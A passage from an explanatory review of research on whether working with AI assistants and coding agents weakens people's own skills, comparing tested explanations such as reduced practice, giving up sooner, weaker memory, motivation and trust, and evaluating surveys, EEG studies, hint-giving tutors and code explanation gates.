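Chess is the longest-running comparison, though its computers are not generative AI. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. The computer served as an opponent, so players still had to think about every move, and they couldn't use it in competitions. Programmers can also practice with AI, but they can ask it for the whole solution instead.

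The lawyers and support workers used assistants, so their results may not apply to agents. Riva and colleagues describe an evaluation of people doing professional tasks with AI agents. Workers in the top quarter for skill did better than the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, and workers in the bottom quarter in only 27%. The evaluation measured skill from the same results, so some people may have been in the top quarter by luck. After using the agents, less skilled workers also gained more trust in them than others did. If that continues for months, the people who most need practice may hand over the most work.

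## Which explanations of the loss have been tested?

The programmer at the online shop may struggle to find the cause of the wrong totals because they have had too little practice at tracing faults. They may also give up sooner than they used to, have met too few errors, remember little of code they didn't write, care less about the work, or have skipped reading the agent's changes because they trusted it too much. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Extra practice would help a programmer who has forgotten how to trace a fault, but may do little for one who still knows how and stops trying after five minutes.

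An experiment that gives AI to a random half of its participants can show that the AI caused a loss without showing how. To test an explanation, researchers have to change the supposed cause, for example by getting some AI users to do more of the work than others, and few have done this.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran three tests, with 1,222 people in the United States, of what happens when people lose access to AI. They recorded how often people skipped a problem as well as how often they solved one. Until the researchers took GPT-5 away, it had each problem and its solution in advance, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?".

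| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI at the end (AI group, comparison group) | Skipped at the end (AI group, comparison group) | Cohen's d for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | 0.42 |

The AI group did worse at solving in all three comparisons, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps (the largest p value is 0.019). The evidence that people gave up sooner is weaker.

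The second experiment corrected two flaws in the first, the uneven exclusions and the panel that only the AI group lost. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3. The remaining 3-point gap in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The skipping gap was no clearer among people who had solved all three early problems. They skipped 7% of the final problems after using AI and 5% without it.

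The third experiment used passages and multiple-choice questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People could use GPT-5 for five questions, then answered three alone. Here the difference in skipping was significant (p = 0.008), but the experiment was small. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passages that fast. The clearest evidence of giving up therefore comes from a different measure than the one used in the fractions experiments.

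Skipping also can't explain the whole loss. If the AI groups had solved every extra problem they skipped, that would close 9 of the 17 points in the first experiment, 3 of the 6 in the second and 7 of the 13 in the third, or about half of each gap. The other half came from wrong answers. Some of the skipping may also reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of persistence. Wrong answers carried no penalty, but people who didn't know how to do a problem may have seen no point in guessing.

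Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After watching an AI finish problems in seconds, people may expect problems to take less time, so working alone feels harder than before. People who never struggle through a problem may also fail to learn what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either idea, but a similar experiment offers a rough check on the first. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), people practised fractions with an AI assistant, then took a final test without it and rated how much mental effort the test had required. The AI group averaged 7.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.6 for people who never had AI, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

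### What people's own choices can't show

The second fractions experiment also seems to show that using AI to get answers causes the loss. Of the people who had GPT-5, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

But the remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, did best of all, at 89%, and using the AI can't explain their score. The short early test missed whatever set them apart, so it could also have missed a difference between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints.

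Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. About 12% of the comparison group would presumably have ignored the AI too. If those people also solved 89%, the rest of the comparison group solved about 75%. People who used the AI, for answers or hints, averaged 68%. So the AI lowered its users' average by about 7 percentage points, rather than the 12 found by comparing the answer-seekers with the whole comparison group. The experiment can't show how much of that loss depended on whether users asked for answers or hints, because they chose for themselves.

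The same doubt applies to the six patterns of use that Shen and Tamkin identified among programmers, as Riva and colleagues note. It also applies to studies with more positive results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that students who had ChatGPT explain things to them kept their gains a week later, while the gains of those who had it write for them faded. Only 9% of the AI users, about six students, were in the second group.

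### Less practice

If AI harms people's skills by doing the practice for them, those who do more of the work themselves while AI is available should do better once it is gone. Wu and colleagues came close to testing this with their logic puzzles by randomizing the price of a hint. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 among people who never had hints, 1.66 among those with expensive hints and 1.32 among those with cheap ones.

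We would expect this order if practice matters, but the evidence for it is weak. Even the difference between no hints and cheap hints is significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test). Everyone also improved a good deal, so the cheap hints at most slowed learning.

Wu and colleagues then looked at how long people thought before they asked for help. They modeled the change in a person's ability as δ = α₀ + α₁θ + α₂S, plus random variation, where θ is the person's starting ability and S is the share of their puzzle time before they asked for a hint. People who never asked count as having worked alone throughout. The estimate for α₂ was 0.125, with a 95% range of 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked alone for a larger share of the time tended to improve more. When the researchers replaced S with the number of hints, the estimate for that term was almost exactly zero.

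This makes sense if practice is what counts. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for three minutes and then takes two hints has had more practice than someone who takes one hint immediately. In the model, an extra minute of thinking alone during the 20 minutes is associated with answers that are 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. But people chose how long to think. Those who enjoy puzzles may both wait longer before taking a hint and improve more, and adjusting for initial ability doesn't account for differences in enjoyment.

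Maier and colleagues changed people's behaviour more directly. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Most practised with an assistant built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The assistant gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request. After each problem, some people saw a short message about how much they had asked the assistant to do and what that meant for their own practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. Another group got both the messages and the points, and another got neither.

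People who saw the messages asked for the full answer on about 11.5% of the problems, compared with 16.5% among those who didn't. They also solved more of the test questions, about 65.5% compared with 60%. The points didn't change either outcome.

Maier and colleagues assigned the messages at random, so the messages caused the better scores. It is less certain that they did so by restoring practice. The drop in requests was less than half a problem per person over nine problems, yet people who saw the messages solved about a third of a question more on the test. That is a large gain from so little extra practice. The messages also told people to pay attention to whether they understood the method, which may have helped by itself.

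The group with the plain assistant solved 62% of the test questions, compared with 65% for people who never had AI, a gap that could easily be chance. It is much smaller than the gaps Liu and colleagues found, which may be because this group lost less practice. They asked for the full answer to only 18% of the problems, and most of them never did so. But the two studies also differed in other ways. For example, Maier and colleagues told people in advance that they would take a test without the assistant.

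Practice also depends partly on time spent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses data from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics website and links a fall in study time after ChatGPT's release to a fall in learning. The study relies on differences in how easily AI can answer the problems and in whether pupils are supervised, rather than on random assignment, so even this much data doesn't settle what caused what.

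Contractor and Reyes held the time fixed, giving 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI, and had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o open on the computer. Everyone then took a test without AI. The AI group scored 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, its lead was 4 points over an average of 50%, though this smaller gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

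The students with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and about 4 points more reading and searching. They therefore had less practice composing sentences but more time to learn the facts and concepts that the test covered. Some of their gain on the first test may come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during it. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later, when the AI group also wrote better essays without help.

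Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less with AI even though they spent as much time on the task as those without it. The part of the work that the AI takes over therefore probably matters more than the time spent. For a test of finding errors, an hour of reading working code is not the same practice as an hour of fixing broken code.

### Working less and learning more

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that practising with AI clearly reduced people's effort and improved their skill. They taught 2,238 adults five principles of professional writing, such as "Less is more" and making a text easy to navigate. A randomly chosen third then practised on a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to those principles. Another third practised alone, and the rest didn't practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without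 AI.

People who practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, and said they had tried less hard. Yet the letters they wrote in the test were 0.38 standard deviations better. The advantage was just as large a day later, when 87% of the participants came back for another test.

People who practised alone, by contrast, wrote no better a day later than people who had gone straight from the lesson to the test (d = 0.05). They had about four minutes and nobody to show them a better version, so they presumably repeated their old habits. Since this practice taught them almost nothing, the AI could hardly do harm by removing it.

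A later experiment with 2,003 people tested why the tool helped. As before, some people practised with it and some practised alone. Others only looked at a letter that the AI had improved, which they couldn't edit. These people typed nothing and spent over two minutes less on this step than those who practised with the tool, but they improved just as much. They also did better than those who practised alone, both immediately (d = 0.37) and a day later (d = 0.32). So people seem to have learned from the example, and working with the tool seems to have added nothing.

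The quality of the example may matter too. In another experiment, Lira and colleagues compared the AI tool with 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience and sent each person a revised letter with comments. People who practised with AI did slightly better in the test (d = 0.20). When the AI rewrote the letters the editors had received, its versions scored far higher than the editors' versions.

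The scoring may favour the AI, though, because Lira and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each letter against the same five principles the tool was built to apply. People could score well by copying the tool's short paragraphs and bullet points. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human readers and of Claude, a rival model. But the differences were much smaller when other people chose which of two letter writers they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of these comparisons, against 50% for letters by people who had practised alone. The AI group's letters did no better than those by people who had worked with an editor.

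These results don't necessarily conflict with the fractions experiments. Readers can see most of what makes a letter good by reading it, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show them how to solve it. Lira and colleagues make the same point about mathematics and programming, and warn that they tested only one session with AI. Autor and colleagues' junior lawyers showed no average gain, and may have had the same trouble learning from patent claims. A repaired checkout is also more like the fraction problem, because the shop's programmer can see which lines the agent changed but not how to find the fault next time.

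Yao distinguishes competitive programmers who use AI as a substitute for practice from those who use it as a complement. The people who only read a letter fit neither group, since they did no practice for the AI to complement. Looking closely at one good example was enough for them to learn, at least for a skill that consists largely of following five rules.

### Contact with errors

People who never get stuck may not learn how to get unstuck, which would fit the weak debugging scores of Shen and Tamkin's AI group. But no experiment seems to have varied the number of errors alone. In the cover-letter experiment, which comes closest, people who read an example had no chance to make mistakes during practice but still learned more than those who wrote their own letter. So people can learn some things without making errors first, but the result is weak evidence about debugging, where the skill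 is knowing what to do when something goes wrong.

### Memory for one's own work

People usually recognize material better if they produced it themselves than if they read or heard it. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes it as robust. The effect would explain why the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study had so much trouble picking out their own snippets of code.

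The effect can also cause confusion. According to *The AI Memory Gap*, producing material that resembles someone else's can make people worse at remembering who produced what, and programmers often mistake snippets they copied for their own work. A programmer may therefore be sure they wrote a function but understand it less well than if they had.

In Bergh and Vassar's study, ChatGPT users remembered less of their programs and credited themselves with less of the code. But they also spent less time on the tasks than the other group, which might explain why they remembered less. Researchers could separate the effect of producing the code from the effect of extra time by giving both groups the same finished program and 20 minutes with it, and having only one group type it out or rebuild it from memory.

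The generation effect can explain only part of what people lose. It concerns memory for the particular thing a person made, and a programmer who has forgotten last month's code may still be good at reading it. Contractor and Reyes' students wrote less of their essays themselves but remembered more about the subject a week later, because they had spent the time reading. The effect matters a lot to someone who has to repair their own checkout program, because they need to remember it.

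### Lower motivation

Using AI might also make people enjoy the work less when they go back to doing it alone. In 2025, a different team, also led by a researcher named Wu, ran four experiments in which more than 3,500 people did everyday office tasks with or without AI and then a different task on their own. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, brainstorming ideas and drafting emails, according to the researchers' own summary in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People who moved from AI to working alone reported an 11% drop in interest in the work and a 20% rise in boredom, according to Fortune (2025).

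The AI users became less interested, but their work did not clearly get worse. Dataconomy (2025) reports that they did no better on the next task than people who had never had AI, and in some cases did slightly worse. They also felt more in control once the AI was gone. If boredom were a major cause of lost ability, their work should have suffered more obviously. But a short email is easy to write even when bored, so a harder task might give a different result.

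Two other findings suggest that motivation is a minor cause. Maier and colleagues gave people points for doing their own work, which changed neither how much help they asked for nor how well they did afterwards, though points with no money attached are a weak incentive. In Contractor and Reyes' study, students who learned with AI rated learning as 11% more enjoyable than students without it did. They still had the AI while they were learning, whereas the bored office workers had just lost it.

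Studies of whole courses also tend to find that students are more motivated with AI. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a review of such studies, cites one in which Iranian students of English whose lessons included ChatGPT ended up more accurate and more motivated than a comparison group.

AI may discourage people who don't use it, which would be hard to detect in an experiment. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), engineering students in introductory programming courses describe feeling less accomplished when AI shortened the work. Some also said their effort seemed worth less because classmates could get a similar result with little effort, and wondered whether programming skills would keep their value. Students who work by hand also know about AI, so a comparison group would feel the same discouragement, and comparing the groups would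 not reveal it. The evidence comes from students' accounts, and nobody has measured any effect on their learning.

### Too much trust

The best-tested explanation for poor results while the AI is present is that people trust it too much and accept its mistakes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when they had a more accurate program, and participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzles often adopted wrong answers, which the two researchers call cognitive surrender. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that people offered money for accuracy asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. People can also trust an AI too little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, cites research in which people abandoned an algorithm after minor mistakes.

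None of this shows that trust makes people less able to work alone. GPT-5 had the right solutions in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and every hint in the logic puzzles was correct, so people were right to trust the help they got. The fractions group still did worse afterwards, and being misled can't be the reason.

Trust could still matter indirectly, because someone who trusts an AI hands over more of the work and so practises less. To test this, researchers would have to vary how much people trust the same AI, for example by telling half of them that it makes frequent mistakes, and then test everyone's skills without the AI. Riva and colleagues point out that existing experiments on trust and reliance measure people's judgment at the time, not how their abilities develop.

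### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | What researchers varied at random | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice | The price of hints in logic puzzles; messages about people's own use of AI in fraction practice | The most likely main cause. Scores moved in the expected direction, but only weakly with the hint price, and the messages may have helped in other ways |
| Giving up sooner | Only whether people had GPT-5 | Mixed. AI caused more skipping in reading, but not clearly in the better fractions experiment. It could explain about half of the loss at most |
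| No contact with errors | Only whether people had AI | Plausible for debugging, but untested |
| Weaker memory for what one did not produce | Whether an AI or the person wrote the code | Good evidence for a person's own program, little for general skill |
| Lower motivation | Whether people had AI on an earlier task; points for working alone | AI made people less interested in working alone, with little effect on the quality of what they did next |
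| Too much trust | How accurate the AI was; whether accuracy paid | Causes people to accept mistakes while they have the AI. Untested as a cause of lost skill |
| Learning from examples (works against a loss) | Whether people practised or only read an example | Causal for cover letters, up to a day later. Unlikely to hold where the answer hides the method |

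## Do people notice the loss, and what do surveys and brain recordings show?

People who notice that a skill is slipping can practise it or ask a colleague to check their work. The programmer at the online shop will almost certainly notice that they don't understand the checkout, because they will find code in the file that they have never read. They may not notice that they have become slower at tracing faults in general, because the agent now does most of that work.

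Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that experts who work with AI may not notice their skills declining, whereas people who stop doing a job altogether know they are out of practice. A radiologist who works with AI still reads images every day and gets good results, so nothing prompts them to ask how well they would do alone. Yet they may have stopped doing part of the thinking, such as telling apart two abnormalities that look alike. Learners may also think they understand something because they have read a fluent explanation, or think they have considered every possibility when they have seen only the ones the AI offered.

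This argument is theoretical. Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, so they reasoned from studies of older automation and of people who had stopped practising. They also describe the Boeing 747 pilots as showing "major declines" in cognitive skills, although Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of those pilots to compare with. The argument is most convincing for jobs that give little feedback, such as colonoscopy, where a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out that day.

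To test the argument, researchers would have to ask people to predict their unassisted performance at least twice. Suppose a radiologist expects to find 80 of 100 tumours without AI and finds 80. After a year with AI, the radiologist still expects to find 80 but finds 70, so hasn't noticed the loss. A colleague expects 90 and finds 80, then a year later expects 80 and finds 70, and so is overconfident both times but has noticed the whole loss. If researchers tested them only at the end of the year, both would expect 80 and find 70, and they would look equally unaware.

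Nobody seems to have run such a test on people who have worked with AI for months. The existing experiments ask people about a single piece of work, and people often judge themselves well in them. Agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study knew they understood their programs less well than the chatbot users did, and participants in Oertel and colleagues' study were also generally right about their own understanding.

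People are worse at judging what they and the AI produce together. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers were more confident when they had an AI, even though it was wrong about half the time, and METR's developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Someone who judges their skill by the quality or speed of their assisted work could therefore miss a loss of skill. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* uses the term "autopilot performance" for high apparent competence with AI and fragile learning, but this too is a theoretical account.

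### What the surveys measured

Lee and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Participants gave more than 900 real examples and described how much critical thinking they had done (Al-Sibai 2025, *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*). People who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported less critical thinking. People who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues 2026, *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*). Participants also described moving from "doing" the work to "overseeing" it (*Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026).

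The survey is reasonable evidence of how people think they work with AI. It can't support the claim in Al-Sibai's headline, because Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's critical thinking. Al-Sibai also quotes their warning that automation can leave people's judgment "atrophied and unprepared", but this restates Bainbridge's argument and isn't a survey result. Less effort may also be sensible. Lee and colleagues saw the risk of reduced engagement particularly in routine or low-stakes tasks, and barely checking an AI's draft of a lunch invitation doesn't mean someone has lost the ability to check a contract.

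Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, with the strongest link among younger users, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI. AI may have lowered their scores, but people who find analysis difficult also have more reason to use AI.

Age could produce such a link even if AI did no harm. Suppose 100 younger people average 60 on a test and 100 older people average 70, and nobody's score depends on AI. If 80 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones use AI heavily, the heavy users average 62 and the others 68. Comparing people of the same age rules out this explanation, but differences in schooling or ability could still produce a link. *PAUSE* also cites research in which university students who used ChatGPT heavily reported growing difficulty retaining knowledge.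 This suggests some people think they notice a loss, though they may be blaming ChatGPT for ordinary difficulty with their courses.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, while the share who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 86% and then 73%. This is what we would expect if people were losing skill and noticing it.

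But the fall from 90% to 73% is a change from 18 of 20 people to 16 of 22, which could easily be chance. Some people also left between surveys and others joined. The last survey had a larger share of students, who may have been less confident to begin with. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group and ran no significance tests.

They also gave people four mathematical problems, ranging from 20% of 150 to finding the most profitable plan under several constraints. The share of correct answers hardly changed, at 75%, 76% and 72%. This doesn't show that people kept their skills, because they could use ChatGPT.

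The answers to the hardest problem are better evidence of overconfidence. In the last survey, 93.8% of those who gave an opinion thought their solution was correct, which must mean 15 of 16 people. Only 11 of all 23 answers were correct, so at least four of the 15 were wrong if people submitted the solutions they were judging. Elsewhere, Hümmer and colleagues give the share of correct answers as 13% instead of 48%, which would be three answers and mean that at least 12 of the 15 were wrong. Either way, these people misjudged answers that many of them had worked out with ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do alone.

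### Worried doctors and nurses

In June 2026, Lenharo reported a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Lenharo doesn't say who ran the survey or how many people responded.

Health-care workers' worry about losing skills doesn't show that they have lost any. They may worry because they have read about the Polish colonoscopy study, or because they expect to use much more AI. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, those who have lost the most skill may be among the least worried, because their results still look good. So a survey in which only 10% worried wouldn't show that skills were intact.

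### Essay writers wearing electrodes

Brain recordings don't depend on what people notice about themselves. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used EEG to record 54 people's brain activity while they wrote essays. The participants were students from five universities around Boston, according to *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, a *Nature* news article reprinted in *Scientific American*. They had 20 minutes to answer questions such as "should we always think before we speak?" One group of 18 used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, another used Google without AI answers, and a third had no tools.

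Everyone kept the same tool, or none, for the first three of four sessions, which took place over four months. Eighteen people came back for the fourth, in which ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had worked without tools got ChatGPT.

Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, which is roughly how strongly the signals at two electrodes are statistically linked. It was strongest among people who wrote without tools, weaker in the Google group, and weakest among ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also had more trouble quoting their own essays and were the least likely to feel the essays were theirs.

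Lower connectivity doesn't mean that a brain works less well. Kosmyna told *Nature* that higher connectivity can mean that someone is more deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or are overwhelmed. Some difference in connectivity is also to be expected, because composing sentences is a different activity from choosing among ChatGPT's.

The fourth session comes closer to a withdrawal test. When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their connectivity rose but stayed below that of the people who had worked without tools from the start. Relying on ChatGPT may have made them less engaged, or the no-tools group may simply have had more practice, having already written three essays unaided in the study. Kosmyna and colleagues didn't record the ChatGPT users writing alone at the beginning, so they can't show that these users' connectivity had fallen.

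The neuroscientist Adam Green told *Nature* that the choice of topic might also explain the result. In the last session, people wrote about a topic they had already covered, which may use different mental resources than writing about a new one. Brain connectivity also rose when people who had worked without tools switched to ChatGPT, which Green considers the opposite of what one might expect.

### Criticism of the essay study

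Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, a rough calculation gives about 100, still nearly twice as many as took part. A small study can miss a real effect, and it also tends to exaggerate the effects it does find, because only unusually large differences can be distinguished from chance variation.

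The number of statistical tests is another problem. Stanković and colleagues say that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 tests, apparently one for each pair of electrodes. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level. Statistical corrections can deal with this, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell how consistently Kosmyna's team had applied one.

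Kosmyna and colleagues also compared groups by counting "significant connections", meaning links that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. If 60 links were slightly stronger without tools and 40 were much stronger with ChatGPT, the group without tools would have the higher count, although the ChatGPT group could have stronger connectivity overall. In the beta frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools.

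The behavioural results also have weaknesses. People who used Google could quote their essays as well as people without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more outside help always leads to a greater loss. Quoting also tests memory for wording, which people would be expected to have for sentences they wrote themselves. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but according to Stanković and colleagues they didn't report the results. For the last session, Kosmyna and colleagues report in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than people who had switched to ChatGPT, and in another place they report the reverse.

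In their abstract, Kosmyna and colleagues write that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" over four months, but they are more cautious elsewhere. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann answer "No!" when asked whether language models make people "dumber", and ask journalists not to write about "brain rot" or "damage". On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team calls its conclusions preliminary and notes that it didn't separate stages such as finding ideas and writing, so the recordings can't show which part of the work differed most. There seems to be no peer-reviewed version yet.

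The term "cognitive debt" has also caused some confusion, because Kosmyna and colleagues use it for reduced brain engagement, while Storey uses it for a team's lack of understanding of its own program. An EEG recording can't show whether a team has cognitive debt in Storey's sense.

### Brain recordings of programmers

Two studies from 2026 recorded programmers instead of essay writers. Burelli and colleagues had students in Italy and Denmark program both with and without AI. They measured the ratio of theta to alpha brain waves, which tends to rise as a task demands more of working memory. The ratio was lower with AI during the first task, but not clearly lower during the second. Blinking, which they interpreted as another sign of reduced engagement, increased with AI only during the second task. Sweating and heart rate didn't differ measurably between the two conditions.

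Without AI, the students' sweating was related to how well they performed, but with AI it wasn't. Perhaps the AI did enough of the work that the result depended less on the student. Similarly, Balepur and colleagues found that students' web programming skills predicted the quality of the games they made with a chatbot but not with an agent.

Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, compared an agent with a chat assistant. Eleven students each worked for 20 minutes with Cursor's agent and 20 with GitHub Copilot's chat, one session on their own project and the other on a program they had never seen. They estimated mental load by dividing a similar theta-alpha ratio during the work by its resting level and taking the natural logarithm. On students' own projects, the median load was 0.94 with the agent and 0.67 with the chat assistant, so the ratio was about 2.6 and 2.0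 times its resting level. On the unfamiliar program, the load was also higher with the agent, at 0.49 against 0.25.

The agent users' greater brain activity probably doesn't mean they understood more. They read code in only about a third of the stretches between prompts, compared with about two thirds with the chat assistant. They mostly described what the program should do and then checked the running application. Schutz and colleagues didn't test understanding, but Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that agent users understand less. The extra load may come from writing more detailed requests and judging changes the students hadn't made themselves.

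Schutz and colleagues also compared activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which some researchers use to gauge whether people feel drawn to an activity or want to withdraw from it. When students used the agent, the readings stayed close to neutral, even on their own projects. Schutz and colleagues call this "interest atrophy", but two 20-minute sessions can't show interest fading over time. The readings for students using the agent on their own projects also come from only three people, because the headset failed to record a usable signal for two others.

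## Which ways of using AI preserve skill?

People who don't notice that they are learning less have no reason to change how they use AI. In a Turkish high school, pupils who had practised mathematics with a chatbot did worse than their schoolmates in an exam without it, but didn't think they had learned less. Safeguards built into the tool don't depend on people noticing. People using a tool with safeguards can learn more than those using ordinary AI and still learn less than those working without AI, so the most useful experiments compare all three groups.

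### A tutor that gave hints

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the Turkish trial. It was published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part, and each class was randomly assigned to practise with a plain chatbot, an AI tutor, or only books and notes. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised and took an exam without notes or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

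The chatbot and the tutor both ran on GPT-4. The chatbot's instructions contained the problem and told it to help the pupil. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected. The tutor was to ask for the pupil's own work before helping, give as little help as possible at first, and never give the full solution. In one problem, pupils had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor was to begin by asking what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn anyone who thought the slope was 2 (it is 2/3).

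| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

The chatbot group scored about 0.19 standard deviations lower in the exam than the group with only books. The tutor group did about as well as the books group, with a true difference probably between 3 points lower and 2 points higher. So the tutor prevented most or all of the harm but didn't improve learning. Its pupils solved far more problems in practice and believed they had done better in the exam, but their success in practice didn't carry over to similar problems in the exam.

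The tutor differed from the chatbot in two ways, because it had the correct answers and it withheld them from pupils. When Bastani and colleagues tested the chatbot on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered pupils' practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils were mainly copying answers, not being misled. This is uncertain, because the estimated exam loss for problems that the chatbot always got right is 3.5 points, which is about two thirds of the loss at its average error rate and could be due to chance.

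The chatbot's users mostly just asked for the answer. The tutor's users sent more messages, increasingly tried problems themselves, and spent 13% more time with their tool.

The tutor trial is also the best test here of the common advice to attempt a problem before asking AI. But the tutor combined that rule with hints and teachers' notes, so the trial can't separate the rule's effect from theirs. Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles don't isolate the effect either, because people chose how long to think before taking a hint.

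### Explaining code before accepting it

Another option is an "explanation gate", which requires programmers to explain an AI's code before adding it to a program. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this with 78 students and recent graduates of short coding courses. They had up to 90 minutes to build a web page on which students choose courses. A random third worked by hand, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model with the gate.

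The gate blocked the AI's code until the person had explained how it worked. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Saying that a button adds a course to the list scored 1. Explaining that the program waits for the database to confirm before updating the list scored 3, the pass mark. People who failed got guiding questions and tried again, and they needed 2.4 attempts on average.

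Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a bug in each person's program. The bug made the page show a course as added before the database had confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the user reloaded. Everyone had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| Group | Score for the first program | Average building time | Repaired the fault without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 88 min | 18 of 26 (69%) |
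| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with explanation gate | 89% | 65 min | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate group took about 16 minutes longer than the group with unrestricted AI, but still finished well before the people working by hand. By a rough calculation, the gate group's advantage in repairs could be anywhere from 14 to 63 percentage points.

The test favoured the gate, however. Whenever the gate appeared, people had to explain how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the page keeps track of), and the planted fault was in a state update. So the gate may have taught people how their program worked or pointed them to the part that was about to break. A fairer test would plant a fault that the gate's question didn't mention. Adding a group that spent the same extra time reading the code without explaining it would show whether the explaining matters.

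The comparison with handwritten code is also shaky. On average, people working by hand had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, and Sankaranarayanan confirms a working enrolment system only for the two AI groups. The evidence that the gate beat unrestricted AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that it nearly matched working by hand.

### A map of the program

Vibe-GUIDE, which Chou and colleagues tested in September 2026, is designed to keep programmers informed without interrupting them. It shows a graph beside the chat with an agent. Each of its up to eight boxes stands for something the program does, such as detecting duplicate payments in an expense tracker, and labelled arrows show how these parts work together. A box blinks while the agent works on that part of the program and stays highlighted after a change.

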